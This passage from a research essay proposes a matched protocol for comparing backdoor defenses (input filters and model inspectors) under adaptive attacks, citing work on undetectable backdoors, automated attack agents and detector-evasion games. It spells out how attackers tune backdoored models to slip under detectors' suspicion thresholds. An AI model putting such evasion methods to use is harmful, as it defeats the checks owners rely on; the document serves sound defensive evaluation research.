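The second objection is that evading a filter may take less access and effort than evading an inspector. An attacker may only need to contribute a few reviews to get a reworded trigger past a filter, but may need control over the training to reshape a model's representations. Far more people can contribute a review than can train the model. If evading the inspector does require that control, the inspector stops most attackers because they can't adapt, and a comparison that gives every attacker control over training leaves out this advantage.

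This is a real merit, but not every inspector has it. Attackers evaded some inspectors on image data by poisoning alone, and an attacker who already trains the model can adapt by changing the training intensity, which takes little extra effort. The extra work a defense forces on an attacker can also be too small to matter. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense doesn't provide security in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can overcome it in a day.

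Matching sets the same upper limit for both attackers and doesn't require them to spend the same amount. If one attacker succeeds cheaply and the other needs the whole allowance, researchers can report both costs. They can also repeat the comparison at several levels of access. With invented numbers, the remaining ASR might be:

| What the attacker controls | After the filter | After the inspector |
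|---|---|---|
| 1% of the training data | 70% | 15% |
| The whole training process | 75% | 85% |

A researcher who published only the second row would conclude that the filter is 10 points better. But an owner who trains a classifier on public reviews faces the attacker in the first row, where the inspector is 55 points better. The second row applies to someone who downloads a finished model, so averaging the rows would mislead both users.

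### Whether anyone can equalize effort

Rounds and computing time are easy to count, but they may not be what makes an attack succeed. The best evidence for this objection comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who report that the share of adversarial-example defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Even so, they broke the thirteen defenses in their study using existing tools and simpler attacks than those in the original papers. They succeeded because they identified the part of each defense that mattered and chose the right objective to optimize; the original teams already had enough computing power and software. On this view, two attackers with identical budgets can still be badly matched in skill, which no budget measures.

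Later results contradict Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, so giving both sides the same automated attacker remains a possible way to make a comparison fair. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a search tool tested on 24 defenses. The tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than the leading standard tool for 10 of the models, and did about as well or slightly better for the others.

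Language models have since taken over more of the work of designing attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) found that their strongest group of AI agents broke 87% of defenses rewritten as teaching exercises and 37% of defenses in researchers' own code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the real defenses, and the later Claude Opus 4 broke 30%. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the figures understate what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working within a fixed computing budget designed new attack algorithms. The best one succeeded 100% of the time against SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, while the best earlier automated method succeeded 82% of the time. The paper proposes automated attack research as the minimum standard for testing defenses. However, the agents developed the SecAlign attack on unrelated models, so the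 result is better evidence that automated attacks can be strong than that agents can tailor them to a particular defense.

Human attackers still had an advantage over automated attacks in late 2025. Nasr and colleagues organized a competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, including ones that were hard for automated attacks. All of this work concerns adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection, where the attacker can try again on the same model. A backdoor attacker often has to train a new model for each attempt, which makes an automated search slower and more expensive.

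The objection is right that each defense needs its own attack, but wrong that only people can design one. Researchers may try harder to break a rival's defense than their own. Giving the same agent the same budget against both defenses removes this important source of bias, but not every inequality. An earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. A filter written in old code could therefore look stronger than an inspector written in new code, even with the same attacker and budget. The earlier version also put the cost of an attack at between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so researchers can afford to repeat the test with several agents, at least for defenses of this kind.

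### Backdoors that no inspector can find

The last objection is that a sufficiently powerful attacker makes the comparison pointless. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one.

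Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist in two settings.

- **The defender can only query the model.** The company can put a backdoor into any classifier by using a digital signature scheme, a cryptographic method that lets only the holder of a key produce valid signatures. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. This guarantee doesn't cover an inspector that reads the weights.
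- **The defender has the weights and the training data.** The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. The proofs cover two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. They also assume that certain mathematical problems, which cryptographers believe to be hard, really are hard.

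If the threat model allows the second attacker, no efficient inspector does better than chance on those models. This has been proven, so experiments can't add anything to the inspector's side of the comparison. A filter might still help. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a defense that adds random noise to each input, which can neutralize the backdoor if the defender knows how much a trigger can change the input. But an attacker who knows what noise to expect can prepare a trigger that survives it. The outcome of the comparison would depend almost entirely on that one assumption about the attacker, so it wouldn't show which inspectors or filters are better made.

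Limiting the attacker's access makes the comparison informative again, but it leaves out an attacker whom some owners face. A bank must still consider that its supplier may be dishonest. It would do better to prevent the attack, for instance by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring proof that the supplier used them. A comparison of filters and inspectors is useful to owners whose attackers have less control.

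Poisoning seems the natural limit to set on what the attacker can do. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted by poisoning would not be undetectable in their sense, and Kaneko (2026) proves a related result in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If an attacker uses only labeled examples to teach a model a secret rule for recognizing triggers, a defender with as many labeled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

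Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It assumes that the defender has examples of triggered inputs, which most inspectors lack, and that the triggers in training and deployment come from the same distribution. The proof therefore doesn't cover attacks such as Adaptive-Blend, which use a weaker trigger in training than in deployment.

Limiting the attacker to poisoning is still not enough, as Pichler and colleagues show. Their attacker replaces a share of the training samples and has no influence over the training itself. They ask whether one detector could work for every possible dataset and every possible backdoor. Even if it sees the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean samples, it needs a training set of roughly

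*N* ≥ √( β · |*X*| · ln(1/(2α)) )

samples, where |*X*| is the number of different samples that could exist, α is the permitted error rate and β is the permitted overlap between the clean and backdoored distributions. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, with an error rate of 10% and an overlap of 0.001, this comes to at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 for training. If the number of possible samples is infinite, there is always some combination of data and backdoor on which the detector does no better than guessing. Pichler and colleagues extend the result to detectors that judge single inputs, so it limits filters as well as inspectors.

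The theorem is so strong because it puts few limits on the data or the attack. The clean data can follow any distribution, including ones that real photographs or reviews would never follow, and the altered samples don't have to make the model misbehave. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific cases, provided the detector makes assumptions about the data or the attack. A threat model for a comparison therefore has to name the task, the permitted kinds of trigger, the minimum attack success and the attacker's access. Both defenses may rely on those restrictions, and both attackers should be free to do anything within them.

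## A matched protocol, step by step

A team with a filter, an inspector and a few weeks of computing time could run a matched comparison in eight steps. Some steps follow published guidance or practice, and others are new proposals.

| Step | What the team does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chooses one task, one model family and one threat model | Published guidance |
| 2 | Sets both defenses to the same cost on clean use | Published practice, but the common unit is new |
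| 3 | Starts every attack from the same base attack | New |
| 4 | Adapts the base attack to each defense with equal access, computing time and trials | Published guidance, but the shared problem and the budgets are new |
| 5 | Runs static, filter-adapted, inspector-adapted and jointly adapted attacks on the filter, the inspector and both together | New |
| 6 | Requires a minimum ASR without any defense | Published practice |
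| 7 | Lets each defender revise once, then attacks again | Adapted from a published experiment |
| 8 | Reports the worst case, attack success against budget, and uncertainty | Mostly published guidance |

In the movie-review classifier example, the attacker fine-tunes BERT and supplies the finished model, so the owner has no training data to search. The filter checks each review, and the inspector checks the model once. A trigger may be any wording that leaves the review's sentiment unchanged for human readers. The attacker knows how both defenses work, but not the clean data or the random seeds that the owner used to set them up.

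The base attack inserts a fixed sentence. The team chooses this attack before running either defense, so that nobody can pick one that favors the defense they prefer. A single base attack can still favor one defense by chance, so a team that has the resources should repeat the comparison with another base attack.

### One outcome for three kinds of verdict

A filter rejects inputs, some inspectors reject training samples, and others reject whole models. The owner cares how often the attacker still succeeds once the system is in use, and all three verdicts can be converted into that number. For *M* models from the same attack and *N* triggered inputs,

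remaining ASR = (1/*M*) Σₘ *A*(*m*) · (1/*N*) Σᵢ *P*(*m*, *i*) · *S*(*m*, *i*)

Here *A* is 1 if the inspector accepts model *m*, *P* is 1 if the filter passes input *i*, and *S* is 1 if the model then does what the attacker wants. Each is 0 otherwise.

- **Verdict on an input.** Without a model inspector, *A* is always 1. If the filter edits inputs, as ONION does, *S* refers to the edited input.
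- **Verdict on a training sample.** The owner deletes the flagged samples and retrains, and *m* is the retrained model.
- **Verdict on a model.** A rejected model contributes zero because the owner never uses it. If the inspector accepts 80 of 100 models and each has an ASR of 90%, the remaining ASR is 72%.

For filters, this matches the "attack success rate under defense" in *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (2023), which is the share of triggered inputs that both escape detection and succeed. The extension to rejected models is new.

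*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports results for a filter and an inspector in nearly this form, giving the share of clean images each one blocks and the "effective" ASR that remains. On models trained on ImageNet, the effective ASR of the Blend attack was 26.5% with STRIP and 15.7% with Spectral Signatures. STRIP did better against WaNet, with an effective ASR of 79.9% compared with 92.3% for Spectral Signatures. However, STRIP blocked more clean images in seven of the eight cases, so the two defenses were not compared at the same false positive rate.

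The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* gives repaired models a single score, called fidelity, that combines the repair's protection and its drawbacks. The report counts any filter that runs at test time as part of the repaired model.

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

A single score that combines attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy can hide a large difference in protection. Suppose an attack starts with an ASR of 95% and the model has a clean accuracy of 90%. A defense that leaves an ASR of 10% and an accuracy of 81% has a fidelity of 0.81. One that leaves an ASR of 20% and doesn't affect accuracy has a fidelity of 0.79. The attacker succeeds twice as often against the second defense, yet the scores are nearly equal. Fixing the allowed accuracy loss in advance and comparing only the remaining ASR avoids this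 problem.

### The same cost on clean use

Setting limits on false alarms and decision time is established practice in malware detection. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes a Microsoft contest in which every defense had to flag at most 1% of harmless files, catch at least 90% of malicious ones and decide within five seconds. The organizers checked this on files that the contestants had never seen. After this check, attackers tried to get 50 malware samples past each defense without breaking the malware.

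A filter and a model inspector need a common unit, because a rejected review and a rejected model are very different losses. The proposed unit is the share of correct answers that the owner loses when there is no attack:

cost = 1 − (correct answers with the defense / correct answers without it)

A filter that rejects 5% of clean reviews makes the classifier about 5% less useful. An inspector that rejects 5% of clean models causes the same loss on average if a rejected model leaves the owner with nothing. An owner who can get another model within a day loses much less and could use a far stricter inspector. The team therefore has to state whether a rejected model can be replaced. The example assumes it can't and limits the loss from each defense to 5%. When both defenses run together, the team resets their thresholds to keep the combined loss within 5%.

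Defenses also take time to run. The team reports running time separately because it can't be converted into a number of lost answers. Abad and colleagues found that only about 5% of the papers they surveyed reported execution times.

### One problem for both attackers

Both attackers solve the same problem. Among the attacks *a* that the threat model allows, they

maximize ASR(*a*)

subject to: loss of clean accuracy ≤ ε and *s*(*a*) ≤ τ

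where *s* is the suspicion score that the defense computes and τ is the threshold above which it raises an alarm. In the example, ε is one percentage point. The score belongs to the whole model if the defense is a model inspector. If it is a filter, each triggered review has its own score, and only successes on reviews below the threshold count.

An attacker who controls the training can turn the problem into a loss function:

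*L* = *L*(task) + λ · max(0, *s* − τ)

*L*(task) is the usual error on clean and triggered inputs, and λ is a weight the attacker tunes. The second term is zero once the score is below the threshold, so the attacker gives up no more attack strength than necessary. For ONION, *s* would be the highest suspicion score among the trigger's words. For DAN, it would be the largest adjusted distance in any layer, and for Neural Cleanse, the anomaly score, with a threshold of 2.

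This follows two recommendations from Tramèr and colleagues. The first is to attack the full defense, or something close to it, with no more loss terms than necessary. The second is to use a consistent loss, one where a better value always means a stronger attack. They found that many evaluations used losses that an attacker could optimize perfectly and still fail. The published attack on DAN has this weakness because it minimized a sum of distances, while DAN uses the largest distance.

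*Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much an attacker can gain by including the defense in the optimization. The defenses were simple image transformations, which suppressed some attacks optimized without them. When the attacker applied the transformation while optimizing the triggered image, the ASR rose to between 82.5% and 93.0% under JPEG compression and to at least 97.0% under blurring. The paper calls this increase "Recovery", which is the same as the adaptation gap.

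Some scores don't have a usable gradient, such as those from ONION, which deletes whole words, and Neural Cleanse, which runs its own search. The attacker can instead use a smooth approximation of the score, or try many variants and keep the best. Tramèr and colleagues used both approaches.

The accuracy limit keeps attackers from evading a defense by supplying a noticeably less accurate model. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), one adaptive attacker copied the final part of a clean network, froze it and trained the backdoor into the rest. This attack partly evaded the detector, but it reduced accuracy and ASR more than another attack that only penalized unusual weights.

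### A budget for each attacker

For a model of BERT's size, a reasonable budget for each adapted attack is 50 trials and 100 hours on one graphics card. A trial is one complete candidate, including its trigger, training settings and score from the attacker's own copy of the defense. The attacker stops on reaching either limit.

Both limits are needed because an attempt against an inspector can take far longer than one against a filter. The defenders also get equal tuning, as Abad and colleagues recommend.

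The jointly adapted attack must satisfy both suspicion limits with the same budget as the other attacks, because an attacker doesn't gain resources when the owner adds a defense.

After tuning, the team trains 100 new models with the best settings for each attack and scores only those. This removes the bias from selecting the best of 50 noisy trials, which usually looks better than it is.

These budgets are proposals, and no experiment has shown that 50 trials are enough. The team should therefore report the best result after various numbers of trials, as in this invented example.

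| Trials | Filter-adapted attack, remaining ASR after the filter | Inspector-adapted attack, remaining ASR after the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (static) | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 38% | 15% |
| 10 | 47% | 31% |
| 25 | 54% | 58% |
| 50 | 55% | 72% |

The inspector is better against an attacker who makes 10 attempts, and the filter is better against one who makes 25. The attack on the filter has leveled off, but the attack on the inspector is still improving, so 72% probably understates what an attacker could achieve against the inspector with more attempts.

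### The full results table

The next table continues the example, with invented numbers throughout. The inspector judged 100 models from each attack.

| Attack | ASR, no defense | Models accepted | After filter | After inspector | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 98% | 10 of 100 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Filter-adapted | 92% | 15 of 100 | **55%** | 14% | 8% |
| Inspector-adapted | 90% | 80 of 100 | 35% | **72%** | 28% |
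| Jointly adapted | 84% | 70 of 100 | 46% | 59% | **32%** |

The figures after the inspector are the ASR multiplied by the share of models it accepts. For simplicity, the figures in the last column are based on the assumptions that the filter works equally well on accepted and rejected models, and that resetting the thresholds for using both defenses together changes nothing. A real team would measure the combined defense directly.

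Against the static attack, the inspector leaves 10% and the filter 30%, so the inspector looks 20 points better. If the attack were adapted only to the filter, the comparison would be 10% against 55%, and the inspector would look 45 points better. In the matched comparison, where each defense faces an attack adapted to it, the inspector leaves 72% and the filter 55%, so the filter is 17 points better.

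The worst case for each defense is the highest figure in its column, whichever attack produced it. Here each defense does worst against the attack designed for it, but that isn't guaranteed. RAP did much worse against an attack adapted to DAN than against the static version. Testing every attack on every defense reveals such cases without further training.

The joint attack damages each defense less than the attack specialized for that defense, but it does the most damage to the pair. Without the joint attack's row, the pair's worst case would be 28% instead of 32%. The difference could be much larger if each specialized attack were easy for the defense it doesn't target to catch.

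The table can also include the footprint measurements that Tajalli and colleagues recommend, which help explain why an attack evaded one defense and not the other.

### Weak backdoors and repeated attempts

The minimum ASR prevents a failed backdoor from counting as a successful evasion. A minimum of 70% would suit the example. Reese and colleagues describe stricter rules in TrojAI. One question-answering round included a model only if its score on triggered inputs was above 0.75, and a later language-model round included a model only if every trigger had an ASR above 95%.

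A high minimum ASR can leave too little data. Tajalli and colleagues required at least 80%, which excluded 25 of their 76 configurations and left only one each for the attacks with the smallest feature and parameter footprints.

The stronger objection is that an attacker may want a low attack success rate (ASR). In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) trained ordinary backdoors into image classifiers, then partly removed them by training on triggered images with their correct labels. This substantially weakened the detection signals for all four defenses they tried, STRIP and three model inspectors. Their attacker can still succeed because they keep a copy of the model, use it to find a triggered input that works, and submit only that one.

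TrojAI's results on weak backdoors are mixed. In the question-answering round, Reese and colleagues ran the submitted detectors on models that had missed the minimum, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered inputs. The median detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. In the language-model round, they took four detectors that had been perfect on the official models and tested them on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst detector performed close to guessing.

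A weak backdoor can't change the worst case in the results table, because the remaining ASR can't be higher than the ASR without a defense. But that holds only if the attacker gets one attempt per input. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With an ASR of 5% per attempt, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success. Variants of the same review are not independent, so the real figure would probably be lower. The attacker's search could also succeed on a clean model by finding its ordinary mistakes, so the team should run the same search on a clean model and subtract that success rate. Riaz and Yu made a similar comparison and found that it took substantially fewer optimization steps to reach the target label on the weakly backdoored models than on clean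 ones.

Weak backdoors should go in a separate table that states the number of attempts. They belong in the main comparison only if the threat model lets the attacker search before submitting.

Repeated attempts can undermine an inspector too. Suppose the attacker can run the owner's exact inspector, with the same data and seeds. In the results table, the inspector accepts 10 of 100 static models. If acceptance varies by chance from one training run to the next, the attacker needs to train about ten models on average to find one that passes, and that model has the full ASR of 98%. The table's average ASR of 10% applies to an attacker who has to submit a model without knowing the verdict. The threat model must therefore specify which parts of each defense stay secret.

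### One revision for each defender

In *Game of Trojans*, Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2024) had an attacker and a defender respond to each other for 20 rounds. The defense was MNTD, a model inspector that feeds random inputs to many clean and backdoored models and trains a classifier on their outputs. In each round, the defender retrained the detector on the latest backdoored models, and the attacker then retrained those models to look clean.

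The two sides pull the same expression in opposite directions. If *h*(*z*) is the detector's estimate of the probability that outputs *z* come from a clean model, the contest is

min over the backdoored model, max over the detector: E[log(1 − *h*(*z*ₜ))] + E[log *h*(*z*꜀)] + *L*(task)

where *z*ₜ are the backdoored model's outputs and *z*꜀ a clean model's. The table gives MNTD's AUC for triggers that cover part of the input completely.

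| Data | Static attack | Attacker moves last | Detector moves last |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.623 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.978 | 0.000 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.986 | 0.000 | 0.781 |
| Spoken commands | 0.994 | 0.036 | 0.277 |

The order of moves matters enormously. On CIFAR-10, the same detector design was useless or fairly good depending on who retrained last.

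Sahabandu and colleagues prove that at the solution of this game, the outputs of clean and backdoored models have identical distributions, so detection is impossible. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Sahabandu, Rajabi and colleagues (2022) describe this result as the attacker winning "with probability one". The experiments did not reach that solution, where the AUC would be 0.5. An AUC of zero means the detector rated every backdoored model as cleaner than every clean one, so reversing its ranking would have identified them all. The attacker had beaten one version of the detector, and retraining restored some of its accuracy on the three image datasets.

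The attack on spoken commands also lowered clean accuracy from 83.3% to 74.8%. An accuracy limit of one point would have ruled it out.

The protocol limits the exchange between attackers and defenders to one revision. Each defender learns how the attacks work but doesn't see the final triggers or models. It gets 50 trials to improve its defense, then resets its threshold to the 5% level. The attackers then adapt again with a new budget. In the example, the worst cases might change as follows.

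| | Before revision | After revision, old attacks | After revision, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 55% | 20% | 50% |
| Inspector | 72% | 12% | 40% |
| Both | 32% | 5% | 24% |

The ranking reverses again, because the inspector gained more from its revision than the filter did. The last column is the main result, because an attacker planting a backdoor next year can read about this year's defenses. The middle column matters to an owner who already has a suspect model, because the attacker can no longer change that model and the owner can inspect it with a method published later.

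One revision is a compromise. More rounds would show whether the results settle, but each adds three tuning budgets and 300 models.

### How many models to train

A verdict on a whole model provides only one data point per training run. If an inspector detects none of *n* backdoored models, the upper end of the exact 95% interval for its true detection rate is the value *p* that satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.025, so *p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

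| Models tested, none detected | True detection rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 240 | 1.5% |

The same figures limit the miss rate when an inspector detects every model. Abad and colleagues tested three inspectors on 10 poisoned models, so even if an inspector had detected all 10, its true miss rate could still have been nearly a third. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* used 240 backdoored models for each adaptive attack, which allows a much tighter limit.

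In the results table, the inspector accepted 80 of 100 models from the attack adapted to it, with an exact 95% interval of 71% to 87%. With an ASR of 90%, the remaining ASR is between about 64% and 79%, which is above the filter's 55%. If the team had tested 20 models and the inspector had accepted 16, the interval would be 56% to 94%, and the remaining ASR would be between about 51% and 85%. That range includes 55%, so the team couldn't say which defense was better.

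False alarms raise the same problem. If an inspector flags 5 of 100 clean models, its actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The filter's rate is much easier to measure, because one model can process thousands of clean reviews. But the ASR that remains after filtering varies between training runs, so sending ten thousand reviews to one backdoored model doesn't show what would happen with another. The team should calculate the filter's uncertainty from the differences between models, as Abad and colleagues' advice to repeat runs implies.

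The full design needs six tuning budgets, three before the revision and three after it, which total at most 600 hours. It also needs 700 final backdoored models and 200 clean ones. Half of the clean models are for setting the inspector's threshold and half are for checking it. At half an hour each, the 900 models take 450 hours. This brings the total to about 44 days on one graphics card, not counting the defenders' revisions or the time to run the inspector on the final models. The successful runs in Abad and colleagues' experiments took more than 170 days.

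### A version for a small budget

A small team can reduce its work the most by choosing an inspector that classifies individual inputs, as DAN does. Each model then provides thousands of results for both defenses, so a few models per attack are enough to detect a large difference.

- **Attacks:** static, filter-adapted and inspector-adapted, with 10 trials for each adapted attack.
- **Final models:** five for each attack, and five clean ones.
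- **Tests:** every attack on both defenses, without a joint attack or a revision.

This takes 40 training runs, or about 20 hours at half an hour each. Suppose all five results for the filter under its own attack are worse than all five for the inspector under its own attack. If the defenses were equally good, a complete separation in either direction would happen by chance in 2 of 252 cases, or less than 1%. That calculation covers only random variation between training runs, not the possibility that one of the attacks was poorly designed, which is a greater risk with 10 trials than with 50.

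The team should keep both adapted attacks, because dropping one would save 15 runs but make the comparison one-sided. Without a joint attack, the team also can't say how well the two defenses would work together.

### Whether anyone has run the full design

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run all eight steps. Four studies that tested both a filter and an inspector show what is missing.

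| Study | Attack adapted to the filter | Attack adapted to the inspector | Defender revises |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Expose Backdoors on the Way* | No | Yes, to DAN | No |
| Sahabandu and colleagues (2024) | Only a general change | Yes, to MNTD | Only MNTD |
| Riaz and Yu | Only a general change | Only a general change | No |
| *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* | No | No | No |

The 2024 *Game of Trojans* paper comes closest to a matched protocol. It uses MNTD, STRIP, Neural Cleanse and TABOR to judge whole models. But for the last three, Sahabandu and colleagues changed the backdoor so that the trigger moves every class to the next one instead of moving them all to a single label, because earlier research had noted that such detectors aren't designed for this. On CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUC fell from 0.833 to 0.583, and Neural Cleanse's fell from 0.586 to 0.502. Neural Cleanse's AUC had little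 room to fall because it was already not far above chance against the static attack.

The change also gives the attacker a different goal. Someone who wants every triggered image to get one particular label can't use a backdoor that assigns a different label to each class. A matched comparison would keep the goal fixed and train the backdoored model directly against STRIP's entropy score and Neural Cleanse's anomaly score, as the paper did with MNTD. It would also let defenders using STRIP and Neural Cleanse respond to the attack.
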